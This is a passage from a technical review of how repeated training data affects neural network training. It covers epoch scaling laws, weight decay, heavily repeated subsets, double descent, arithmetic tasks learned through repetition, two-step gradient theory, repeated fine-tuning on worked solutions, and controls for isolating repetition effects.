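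This changes the advice on how to spend computation when text is scarce. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeats as fresh, always recommends more epochs as compute grows. Lovelace and colleagues' law recommends a larger model and, beyond a certain point, fewer epochs. They tested this by training the models that each law recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, the Chinchilla law called for 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and their own law for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, so lower is better.)

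Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models trained for more epochs. Their formula used constants for single-pass training from another group's experiments, and Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict to those constants. The borrowed constants explained 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, and refitted ones explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the formula also favours larger models.

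Chai and Xiong give different advice, but it mostly applies to a different range of model sizes. For 500 million unique tokens, they use their fit to recommend increasing model size and epochs together, up to 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. The fit covers only runs with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model had 0.7.

### Stronger weight decay and altered repeats

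The best number of epochs depends on weight decay as well as the data. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the coefficient P in the simple penalty fell from 0.023 to 0.007, a drop of about 70%. For the model in the table above, the constants fitted at a weight decay of 1.0 predict that the best stopping point is 12 or 13 epochs instead of eight, with a loss about 0.04 nats lower.

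In single-epoch training, strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget, so it helps only once overfitting is severe enough to outweigh that disadvantage. According to the law, with 250 million unique tokens this happens at about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. At roughly three times that budget, the best recommended model had a perplexity of 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the standard setting.

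Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* that the best weight decay for scarce data can be ten times the usual value. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used their tuning method on a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million unique tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1 and the best number of epochs, the loss was 3.88. Tuning weight decay, learning rate and epochs together lowered it to 3.42. Some of this gain may come from the learning rate, but it is far larger than choosing the number of epochs alone could achieve.

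The result also affects the comparison with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words instead of predicting the next one. Earlier studies had found that these models handle repeated data better. Xu and colleagues reproduced this at a weight decay of 0.1, where the diffusion model reached 3.60. With strong weight decay it reached 3.48, about the same as the ordinary model. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poorly regularized ordinary model.

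Masking still helped a little on top of weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second loss term, computed on a copy of each text with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, although it needs an extra pass through the network for every batch.

Masking makes each repeat slightly different, and so does varying how text is split into tokens. Chai and Xiong varied the tokenization for a 45-million-parameter model, so the same bytes could appear as different tokens in each epoch. This slightly hurt performance in runs of up to four epochs but helped at eight or more. Between 4 and 16 epochs, the loss rose by 0.218 bits per byte with ordinary repeats and by only 0.054 with varied ones. At least part of the damage from heavy repetition therefore depends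 on the model receiving exactly the same input each time.

### Repeats mixed with fresh text

The studies above mostly repeated the whole corpus, but developers often repeat only a small, valuable source and keep the rest of the text fresh. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example a limited amount of German text combined with practically unlimited English text. The loss on new German text was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over the German data.

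They attribute this tolerance to the fresh text, from which the model keeps learning things that also help with German. As in training on a single corpus, larger models began to overfit after fewer passes, but they reached a lower loss first.

The share of repeated text matters a great deal. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, took 80% of all training tokens from a scarce source of 100 million tokens. On mathematical text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16 in all twelve pairs of runs, even though the 16-pass runs also had twice as much fresh text and twice as many training steps. A number of passes chosen on a small model can therefore be much too high for a larger one.

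Repeating only part of the data still did some harm in Chai and Xiong's experiments. They compared nine partly repeated mixtures with the same amount of entirely fresh text from the same source, and all nine did worse. In the formula they fitted to these results, doubling the repeated share of the training tokens roughly doubles the harm if the number of passes over the repeated text stays the same. For the same total number of repeats, repeating many texts once did slightly less harm than repeating fewer texts several times.

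Sedova and colleagues found a related trade-off when selecting web pages by quality. The top 1% of their pages contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best model that used those pages had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, compared with 2.33 for one that used pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The somewhat worse pages were more useful because there were many more of them.

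The timing of repeats can matter even more than the choice of text. Chai and Xiong compared the usual order, in which every pass covers the whole corpus, with one that repeated each portion several times in a row before moving on. With the same text and number of repeats, consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. They also nearly eliminated the gap between the loss on training text and on unseen text, so a small gap doesn't guarantee a good model. The gap probably shrank because the model had forgotten much of the earlier text by the end.

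All these studies count exact repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), which argues that what counts as a duplicate changes as models grow. If larger models treat paraphrases more like exact copies, a corpus has less unique text for a large model than for a small one, and formulas fitted to small models would underestimate the harm from repetition in large ones.

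### A few texts repeated many times

Even a small amount of heavily repeated text can noticeably damage a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens were fresh and the other 10% came from a small pool of text repeated many times. They varied the size of the pool, which could be 1% of the training tokens repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

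Damage was greatest in the middle of this range. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times. Its loss on new text was then nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less harm.

Repeated data hurt copying more than general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with a paragraph repeated 11 times, which is easy to predict for a model that can copy. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, some models copied no better than models a third of their size, while their overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. Their induction heads were also weaker. When the name "Potters" had already appeared in a text, one small model trained on fresh text gave its ending a probability above 97%, while its counterpart trained with repeats gave it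 less than 4%.

Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage as a trade-off. Suppose that the 800-million-parameter model could memorize the repeated pool completely, reducing its loss on 10% of the tokens to 0, at the price of raising its loss on the rest from 2.0 to 2.2. Its average training loss would be

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the exchange is a net gain even though it makes the model much worse on new text. A large pool repeated a few times is too large to memorize, and a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity. They suspect the worst case is a pool the model can just about memorize by using a large part of its capacity.

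#### The size of the worst pool

Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, most of them trained on an amount of text suited to their size. They again took 10% of the tokens from the repeated pool, and they tested up to 20,000 repeats. The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to about 155 at 344 million. Their fitted trend gives about 66 repeats at 800 million parameters, reasonably close to the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found in a different setting.

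At the worst point, loss was only 1% to 4% higher than without repetition. But loss falls so slowly as compute increases that even a small rise in loss means a lot of compute was wasted. At its worst, the largest model did no better than a model trained without repeats using 67% of the compute. The 67% is approximate because it comes from a curve fitted to only six runs.

These results make the capacity explanation less convincing. The worst pool for the largest model held about 4.5 million tokens, or roughly 20 million bits at a loss of about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token. Morris and colleagues estimate that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives this model a capacity of 1.2 billion bits, so the pool would fill less than 2% of it. A simple shortage of capacity therefore seems unlikely, although storing text within 155 passes may take up far more of the network than that estimate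 implies.

#### A peak without a transformer

Chudnovsky and colleagues offer another explanation, which does not involve attention heads or deep layers. They analyze linear regression in which the learner observes only some of the features that determine the answer, so the unobserved features act as noise. This noise largely averages out over fresh examples, but all copies of one example carry the same noise, so repeating it makes an accidental pattern look reliable.

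For n fresh examples and d examples that each appear r times, the expected test loss is

s²[1 + Tr(B⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)B⁻¹)], with B = C_u + rC_d

The variance contributed by the unobserved features is s², and x is the vector of observed features. C_u and C_d are the sums of xxᵀ over the fresh and the repeated examples. If the copies were independent examples, the formula would have r in place of r². The trace is the extra error from treating chance correlations in the training data as real patterns.

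With 100 observed features, 9,000 fresh examples and 1,000 further places filled by repeats, the formula gives approximately:

| Copies of each repeated example | Repeated examples | Extra error (as a share of s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9% |

When one example fills all 1,000 places, the model fits it almost exactly, but this distorts only one of 100 directions. Ten examples with 100 copies each are still influential enough to distort ten directions. With 100 examples and ten copies of each, no example has enough influence to cause much distortion.

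The calculation shows that a peak in the middle can arise from statistics alone. It doesn't show that language models are damaged for the same reason, and it doesn't explain why copying degrades most.

### Loss that falls, rises and falls again

A peak over the number of repeats appears across separate runs compared at the end of training. *Epoch-wise double descent* happens within one run, as the test loss falls, rises for a while, and then falls again. Hernandez and colleagues take the term from *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 study of the effect by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues. The test loss in Power and colleagues' grokking experiments followed the same curve, but the second fall came only after tens of thousands of epochs.

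Language models can also show double descent, in which test loss falls, rises, and then falls again. Hernandez and colleagues saw this clearly when 90% of the training tokens came from a pool repeated between 100 and 10,000 times. With 50% repeated tokens, test loss reached a long plateau instead of rising. Both the rise and the plateau occurred as the training loss on the repeated pool approached zero.

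That timing suggests that the model recovers because, once it has memorized the pool, the repeated tokens produce almost no gradient and the fresh ones again determine most of what it learns. If so, the second descent depends on new text and is a different process from grokking, which happens without new examples.

Even the runs that repeated whole corpora the most don't settle whether a language model could recover from overfitting without fresh text. Chai and Xiong stopped at 64 epochs and Lovelace and colleagues at 16, and in some of their settings the loss was still rising with the number of epochs. Lovelace and colleagues note that their law leaves out double descent. If the loss falls again only after thousands of passes, as it does in modular addition, they would have missed it.

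A second descent is unlikely in ordinary pretraining because the loss on new text must first rise. Training makes only a few passes over most of the text and usually ends before that happens. Hernandez and colleagues observed the effect when nine tenths of the tokens were repeated at least a hundred times, which is far from how a model such as Olmo 3 is trained.

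## Skills learned faster from repeated examples

In pretraining, repeated text is at best about as useful as fresh text. But on some arithmetic tasks, networks trained many times on the same examples learn more than networks trained for the same number of steps on new ones. Repeating examples also works better than using new ones when language models are fine-tuned on worked solutions, although part of that advantage has a simple explanation.

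### Arithmetic from limited and unlimited examples

Charton and Kempe trained transformers with 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 1 million. There are about a trillion possible pairs, so random sampling hardly ever repeats one. The researchers compared networks trained on the same total number of examples (D) but different numbers of distinct examples (U). About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, so ordinary accuracy overstates performance. They instead counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a network could identify.

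After about 1 billion examples, networks trained on fresh pairs identified 27 divisors on average. Networks that made about 42 passes over 25 million pairs identified 62. The average was 60 with 50 million distinct pairs and 37 with 100 million.

The best number of distinct pairs (U) depended on the length of training. After only 30 million examples, networks trained on 1 million or 5 million distinct pairs had learned 20 divisors, while all the others had learned 13. Their test loss later began to rise, and they stalled at about 21 and 38 divisors, respectively.

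The contrast was sharper for multiplication modulo 67, again with inputs up to 1 million. Each network in this table processed 600 million examples:

| Distinct examples | Passes | Average accuracy | Networks above 50% | Networks at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
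| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The networks trained on fresh data had learned nothing and always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of the 19 networks trained on 100 million distinct examples learned the task fully, but none of those trained on fresh data did. This is strong evidence that repetition helped under these training settings. Every network used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64, so single-pass training might still succeed with other settings.

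The evidence is weaker for calculating the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices. Four of 30 networks with limited training sets reached 99% accuracy, and none of five with fresh data did. If repetition made no difference, all four successes would still fall in the larger group about half the time. However, chance is a less likely explanation because Charton had found in earlier work that networks of this depth could not learn the task from fresh data.

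Very small training sets fail because a network can overfit before it finds a general method. Charton and Kempe trained ten networks, differing only in their random seed, on 200,000 matrices of size 5 × 5. The test loss levelled off in all ten after about ten passes. In six of them, the loss then rose, and accuracy never exceeded about 2%. In the other four, the loss dropped sharply before overfitting began, and accuracy passed 95%. Those four began to overfit only after about 50 passes.

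### Repeating a small random subset

Charton and Kempe used *two-set training* to combine the repetition of a small training set with the protection against overfitting that a large one gives. They picked a small random set of S examples and drew each training example from it with probability p, and otherwise from the rest of the data. After D training examples, each member of the small set has appeared pD/S times on average.

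In the greatest common divisor experiment, a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 50,000 pairs, and the rest were newly generated. After 600 million examples, each pair in the fixed set had appeared about 3,000 times. Networks trained this way identified 67 divisors, compared with 25 for networks trained only on new pairs.

For multiplication, 15 of 26 networks learned the task fully when trained with a repeated set of 2.5 million examples and p = 0.25, whereas none of 30 did with fresh data alone. The result depended heavily on these settings. With a repeated set of 5 million examples and the same p, none of 26 networks reached 99% accuracy.

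Charton and Kempe then varied the method to find out what mattered:

- **Choice of examples.** Repeating easy pairs, or pairs with large divisors, was no better overall than repeating random ones. Pairs chosen to contain more small numbers and a more even range of divisors did slightly better and reached 60 divisors much sooner, after 88 million examples instead of 373 million. But such pairs also help without two-set training, so this gain says little about repetition.
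- **Number of repeats.** Replacing the repeated set with new examples after every 10 to 100 uses made little difference. Thousands of repeats of the same pair are therefore unnecessary.
- **Composition of batches.** Repeated and fresh examples had to occur in the same batch. When each batch came from only one of the two sets, networks never identified more than 15 divisors, and none learned multiplication.
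- **Optimizer.** Repetition kept its advantage when the researchers added weight decay or dropout, or used AdamW instead of Adam.

Charton and Kempe distinguish these results from grokking, which depends strongly on the optimizer. Their networks trained on millions of examples, not hundreds or thousands, and generalized without a long delay. The multiplication networks needed only 12 to 24 passes.

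### How common items shorten a plateau

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) shows how repetition can shorten the plateau that occurs when two parts of a network are useful only together. In its task, the input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has to learn both the function and which vector to attend to.

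At first the model attends equally to all T vectors, so the relevant one makes up only 1/T of the signal. Let w measure how much of the function the model has learned, and let a be the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

The attention score can't grow until w is above zero, and after that, each makes the other grow faster. The solution for w is sinh(t/(T√d)), so the plateau's length is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

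Now suppose that, with probability p, the last vector is one particular vector that recurs throughout training. The model soon learns the right output for that vector, which makes attending to the last position worthwhile earlier. The extra attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The length of the plateau becomes proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

Using the recurring vector a quarter of the time shortens the plateau by roughly half when d = 64 and by seven eighths when d = 1,024. Simulations closely matched this formula, even when Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on inputs without the recurring vector. A standard two-layer transformer showed the same trend, but the formula no longer fit the results.

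They also trained transformers on a recall task that requires an induction head. The input is a list of paired symbols followed by one symbol from the list, and the model must give its partner. Asking about two of the symbols more often than the others made models learn up to twice as fast, and repeating the relevant symbol within the list made them learn up to four times as fast.

Models trained on lists with too much repetition learned the shortcut of choosing the most frequent partner, so they did badly on lists without repeats. With heavy repetition, however, test accuracy began to rise late in training, much as in grokking. Even in the simpler linear task, the recurring vector helped only temporarily, and varied data gave better results in the long run.

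Only part of each input recurs in these experiments, and the rest is new. A language model could therefore get the same benefit from a single pass over text in which some names and phrases are much more common than others.

### What a second step on the same example adds

A different line of theory concerns exact repeats. It uses the *single-index model*, in which the answer depends on only one direction in the input:

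y = g(z), with z = θ · x

Here x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, θ is an unknown vector of length 1, and g is some function. The main difficulty in training the network is finding θ, because in high dimensions the network's random starting weights are almost perpendicular to θ.

With fresh data, the difficulty depends on the *information exponent* of g, the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z)He_k(z) is not zero, where He_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. The first three Hermite polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Earlier work showed that single-pass training with one example per step needs on the order of d examples if k = 1, d log d if k = 2, and d^(k−1) if k is larger. With d = 1,000 dimensions and ignoring constants, that is a thousand examples for k = 1 and a million for k = 3.

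Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found that using the same batch twice can remove this obstacle. The reason is visible in a calculation with one example and a single neuron, σ(w · x), where σ is a nonlinear function. Let the loss be −yσ(w · x), and start from w = 0. The first gradient step gives

w₁ = ησ′(0) y x

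Take y = z³ − 3z, which has an information exponent of 3. The average movement towards θ is proportional to

E[yz] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0

so the first step reveals nothing about θ on average. A second step on the same example gives

w₂ = w₁ + ηyσ′(w₁ · x) x

The neuron's input w₁ · x is now ησ′(0)‖x‖²y, which contains the right answer y. Since ‖x‖² is close to d, choosing η = c/d makes this input about cσ′(0)y. Expanding σ′ as a power series turns the factor yσ′(w₁ · x) into

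σ′(0) y + cσ′(0)σ″(0) y² + ½c²σ′(0)²σ‴(0) y³ + …

The terms in y and y² still produce no average movement along θ, but the term in y³ does if σ′(0) and σ‴(0) are nonzero, because E[y³z] = 324. After the first step, the weights contain information about this particular example that the second step can use, even though they don't yet point towards θ.

If the second step uses a new example x′ with answer y′, the neuron's input w₁ · x′ contains the old answer instead of y′. The new answer then enters the gradient only to the first power, so this step provides almost as little information as the first.

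Dandi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 5,000 dimensions, batches of 15,000 examples and the same cubic function. The neuron clearly overlapped with θ after two steps on the same batch, but had no overlap when each step used a new batch. When g was an even function, neither method found θ within a few steps, because every power of y is then also even and its average product with z is zero.

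Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, extended the result from finding the direction to learning the whole function. They proved that a two-layer network that takes two steps on each batch can learn any polynomial g from a number of examples proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can succeed if the number of examples grows more slowly than d. The proof also covers even polynomials, because some power of y always lowers the information exponent to 2 or less.

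The proof relies on an artificial training procedure, which trains the two layers separately, uses specially chosen activation functions and partly undoes each pair of steps to keep training stable. Lee and colleagues also tested an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units on the cubic function. The network learned the function from roughly d examples when it trained on them repeatedly, but with fresh batches it failed even to find the direction from far more examples.

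*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) showed that taking two steps on each single example is enough to find the relevant directions of any polynomial from about d(log d)² examples, even when the answer depends on several directions. Some functions, including sparse parities, remain hard. In all these proofs, the advantage comes from using an example a second time, so it doesn't require heavy repetition.

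### Whether the theory explains the arithmetic

Neither mechanism fully explains Charton and Kempe's results. Their repeated subsets were large and random, so unlike the recurring vector, they didn't give the network one easy pattern to learn first.

The two-step calculation assumes that exact repeats follow each other immediately. In two-set training, each of the 50,000 repeated pairs came up about once every 3,100 gradient steps. In the runs with 25 million distinct examples, about 390,000 steps separated successive uses. The first use would have to leave a trace that lasts that long. This is conceivable, because language models retain faint traces of text for a billion tokens or more, but Charton and Kempe leave open how their networks recognize an example they have processed before.

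A real corpus may provide some of the same benefit without deliberate repetition. Dandi and colleagues point out that real examples are often similar, so a near-copy could serve as an example's second use even in single-pass training. Charton and Kempe suspect that quotations, copied passages and duplicated code already have this effect in pretraining. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither study tested them.

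### Repeated mathematics in a small language model

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* reports that a language model can keep improving at mathematics through a surprising number of passes. Its experiments trained a 100-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with different amounts of web text, and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Web text per pass (billion tokens) | Passes at the highest accuracy |
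|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 30 |
| 0.15 | about 125 |
| 0.8 | about 175 |

Increasing the web text to 2.4 billion tokens per pass brought no further gain. The paper attributes the later peaks to spacing, since the model has more time to forget the mathematics before training on it again. Spacing can't explain everything, because the smallest amount of web text lengthened each pass by only 6% but greatly improved accuracy compared with training on mathematics alone. As in two-set training, mixing repeated examples with other data seems to matter in itself.

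All these runs repeated the same mathematics. They suggest that a skill can keep improving for more than 100 passes, but they don't show that repetition works better than the same amount of new mathematics would. The paper calls its results preliminary.

### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

Language models often train on small closed datasets during fine-tuning. To prepare a model for difficult problems, developers commonly train it on long worked solutions written by another model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed amount of this training works better with more solutions or with more passes over fewer solutions.

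They fine-tuned three pretrained models for 51,200 steps, with one solution per step. The table gives their average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of training-solution tokens that Olmo 3 predicted correctly.

| Passes | Distinct solutions | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Training tokens correct, Olmo 3 |
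|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Repetition outperformed single-pass training by a wide margin, even though Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen each model's learning rate by its single-pass results. The gains stopped around the time a model had memorized its training solutions. Olmo 3 then stayed at the same level, while both Qwen models got worse. The smaller Qwen model memorized faster and peaked earlier.

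As Olmo 3 made more passes, its answers improved even though its loss on unseen solutions rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. It also lost less accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, from repeated passes over 200 solutions than from the same number of steps on new ones.

#### Learning to finish an answer

A large part of the improvement came from learning to stop. Models could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer that hit this limit usually had no final result to score. The figures for Olmo 3 on GPQA separate the two effects:

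| Passes | Answers finished | Correct, all answers | Correct, finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. Reasoning may still have improved somewhat, because the single-pass model could have finished mostly easier questions. Even so, these results are better evidence that repetition teaches a model to finish long solutions than that it teaches the model more science.

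Results from training on wrong solutions fit this interpretation. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 separately on solutions with correct final answers and solutions with incorrect ones. After 16 passes, the model trained on incorrect solutions scored 29% on GPQA and 40% on AIME 2024, compared with 23% and 37% for the model trained on correct ones. The incorrect solutions may come from harder problems, which could make them more useful. But the model evidently didn't need correct answers to benefit from repetition, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mainly bring out abilities the model already has.

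#### When more solutions still help

Once a model has made enough passes, additional solutions can still improve it if their source is good enough. With solutions from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, Olmo 3's average accuracy after 16 passes rose from 26% with 400 solutions to 36% with 1,600. With solutions from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, it stayed at 21%.

The largest training set in these experiments was also small by the standards of model developers. Olmo 3's developers used more than 2 million examples and two passes at this stage. A model that trains for that long may learn to finish its answers without further repetition, so the advantage of many passes could be much smaller in a full-sized fine-tuning run.

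## How to test whether an effect comes from repetition

The modular addition study differs from language-model pretraining in more than the number of passes. Its problems have exact answers, its model has many parameters per example, and its training uses strong weight decay, fewer gradient steps and the whole training set at every step. Researchers can test most of these differences separately by changing one condition at a time.

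### Five controls

| Control | What stays the same | Result that points to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Twin run on fresh data | Model, steps, batch size, weight decay | The effect disappears in the twin |
| Different U, same D | Model, steps, weight decay | The effect grows as U falls and the number of passes rises |
| Different D, same U | Model, training examples | The effect starts after a certain number of passes, not a certain number of steps |
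| Noisy answers, either fixed or redrawn at each pass | Model, inputs, passes, steps | The effect appears only when the wrong answers stay fixed |
| No weight decay, on reused and on fresh data | Model, steps | The effect appears in both runs on reused data and in neither run on fresh data |

The most direct control is a second run that differs only in training on fresh data, as in the Deep Bootstrap comparison. This run can't show a train-test gap because every example it trains on is new, so the absence of a gap is weak evidence about the cause. For grokking, comparing when each run learns to answer unseen examples is more informative. If the fresh-data run learns at about the same step, the task is slow to learn, and reuse only lets the network fit its training set early. If the fresh-data run learns much sooner, reuse delays generalization. If it learns later or never, as in Charton and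 Kempe's multiplication experiments, reuse helps.

Some tasks have too few distinct examples for a comparison run that never repeats data. Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on about 153 million pairs, counting repeats, but addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 distinct pairs. Training on that many pairs without repetition would require a modulus of about 12,400, which would make it a different task. The fresh-data controls in that study therefore used other tasks, such as adding five-digit numbers.

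A twin also adds gradient noise if the original run used the whole training set at every step, because the twin's batches vary. Training a third network on random batches from the closed dataset would show how much the noise matters. Power and colleagues observed grokking with batches of 512, so grokking doesn't require full-batch training.

Varying U at a fixed D extends the twin comparison to more than two points. With D at 10 billion targets, for example, U could be 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion, which gives 1,000, 100, 10 or 1 passes. But a smaller U also means less information and more parameters per example, and too little information can cause errors by itself, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean from 50 examples.

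Holding U fixed and varying D keeps the information constant, but longer training increases the number of passes, the number of steps and the exposure to weight decay together. Comparing two datasets of different sizes can help separate these. Suppose one has 1 million examples, the other has 4 million, and both runs use batches of 1,000. An effect that requires 100 passes will start at step 100,000 on the small dataset and step 400,000 on the large one. An effect that depends only on steps or weight decay will start at the same step on both.

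Each run in such a sweep needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, because a snapshot from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes one, with models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and a fixed pool of 1 billion tokens. Its pass counts include passes made during the final stage, when the learning rate falls. A single run can be enough to test effects on individual examples, such as memorization. Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times each inserted text appeared in one training set, so the model, training steps and weight decay were the same for all of them.

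#### Noisy answers

Researchers can add label noise to test whether an effect depends on exact answers. If they replace a quarter of the answers in modular addition with random numbers from 0 to 112, even a network that has learned the rule and the noise rate can't get its expected loss on new answers below 1.73 nats.

The researcher can fix the noise in the training answers or redraw it at each pass. If the noise is fixed, the network can store the wrong answers and push its training loss towards zero. If it is redrawn, the inputs repeat but the answers remain unpredictable, so the loss can't stay below 1.73. An effect that appears only with fixed noise depends on repeating the answers as well as the inputs. Unlimited logit growth should be one such effect. An effect that disappears under both kinds of noise needs exact answers, which text rarely provides.

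#### No weight decay

Removing weight decay is most informative when tested on both reused and fresh data, which takes four runs, with and without weight decay on each. If the effect appears only on reused data with weight decay, it depends on both repetition and weight decay. The closed-dataset runs of Nanda and colleagues fit that pattern. Without regularization, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the network never formed the rotation algorithm. Prieto and colleagues found that a run without weight decay can also stop learning because of rounding errors in the softmax, so such a run is worth repeating with 64-bit numbers.

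### How long weight decay acts

Weight decay takes time to act, so long training and strong weight decay are easy to confuse. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024), Wang and Aitchison describe the weights that AdamW produces as a moving average of past updates:

θ_t = (1 − ηλ)θ_(t−1) + ηλx_t, with x_t = −m_t / (λ√v_t)

Here m_t and v_t are Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square. The contribution of an update made k steps ago is roughly proportional to e^(−ηλk). Below, a "period" means 1/(ηλ) steps, over which that contribution shrinks by a factor of about e.

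In the addition study, η is 0.001 and λ is 1, so a period is 1,000 steps and the full 40,000-step run covers 40 periods. The network generalized after about ten. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with weight decays of 0.3 and 3. They state that weaker weight decay made grokking slower, but then give about 3,000 epochs for 0.3 and 20,000 for 3, so the two figures are probably swapped. If so, grokking took about 6 periods at a weight decay of 0.3, 5 to 10 at 1, and 9 at 3. The number of periods stayed roughly the same even though the number of passes varied about sevenfold. This rough comparison suggests that the delay depends more on how long weight decay has acted than on the number of passes.

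#### The same sum for a language model

Language models usually train with a weight decay of only 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025), and often with a lower learning rate than the addition network. But they train for many more steps. For example, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with about 120 billion parameters that trained on 25 trillion tokens in batches of 25.17 million, or about 993,000 steps. At its peak learning rate of 0.00045, a period is about 22,200 steps, or 559 billion tokens.

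When the learning rate changes, the number of periods is λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Each stage of the schedule therefore counts in proportion to its average learning rate:

| Stage | Tokens (trillion) | Average learning rate (share of peak) | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0.2 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Plateau | 19.8 | 100% | 35.4 |
| Final decay | 5 | 34% | 3.0 |
| Whole run | 25 | 86% | 38.6 |

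The warm-up figure is based on the assumption that the learning rate rises linearly. In the final stage, it falls in proportion to 1 − √x, where x is the share of the stage completed, until it reaches 1% of the peak.

The total is almost the same as in the addition study, so toy runs are not the only ones with long exposure to weight decay. The settings in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) give 86 to 90 periods, depending on the shape of the final decay, and those in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) give 16 or 17. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the learning-rate schedule that Ettinger and colleagues describe gives about 21 if the weight decay was 0.1.

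Long exposure can also be the best choice in single-epoch training. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tuned weight decay for models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. At 1 token per parameter, the best period was about as long as the whole run, and it shrank roughly with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. Counted at the peak learning rate, that implies 4 or 5 periods at 20 tokens per parameter and about 30 at 1,000. (Their text gives 0.01 of the run for the best period at 1,000, which would be 100 periods, but their fitted exponent doesn't support such a steep fall.)

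#### What equal exposure leaves out

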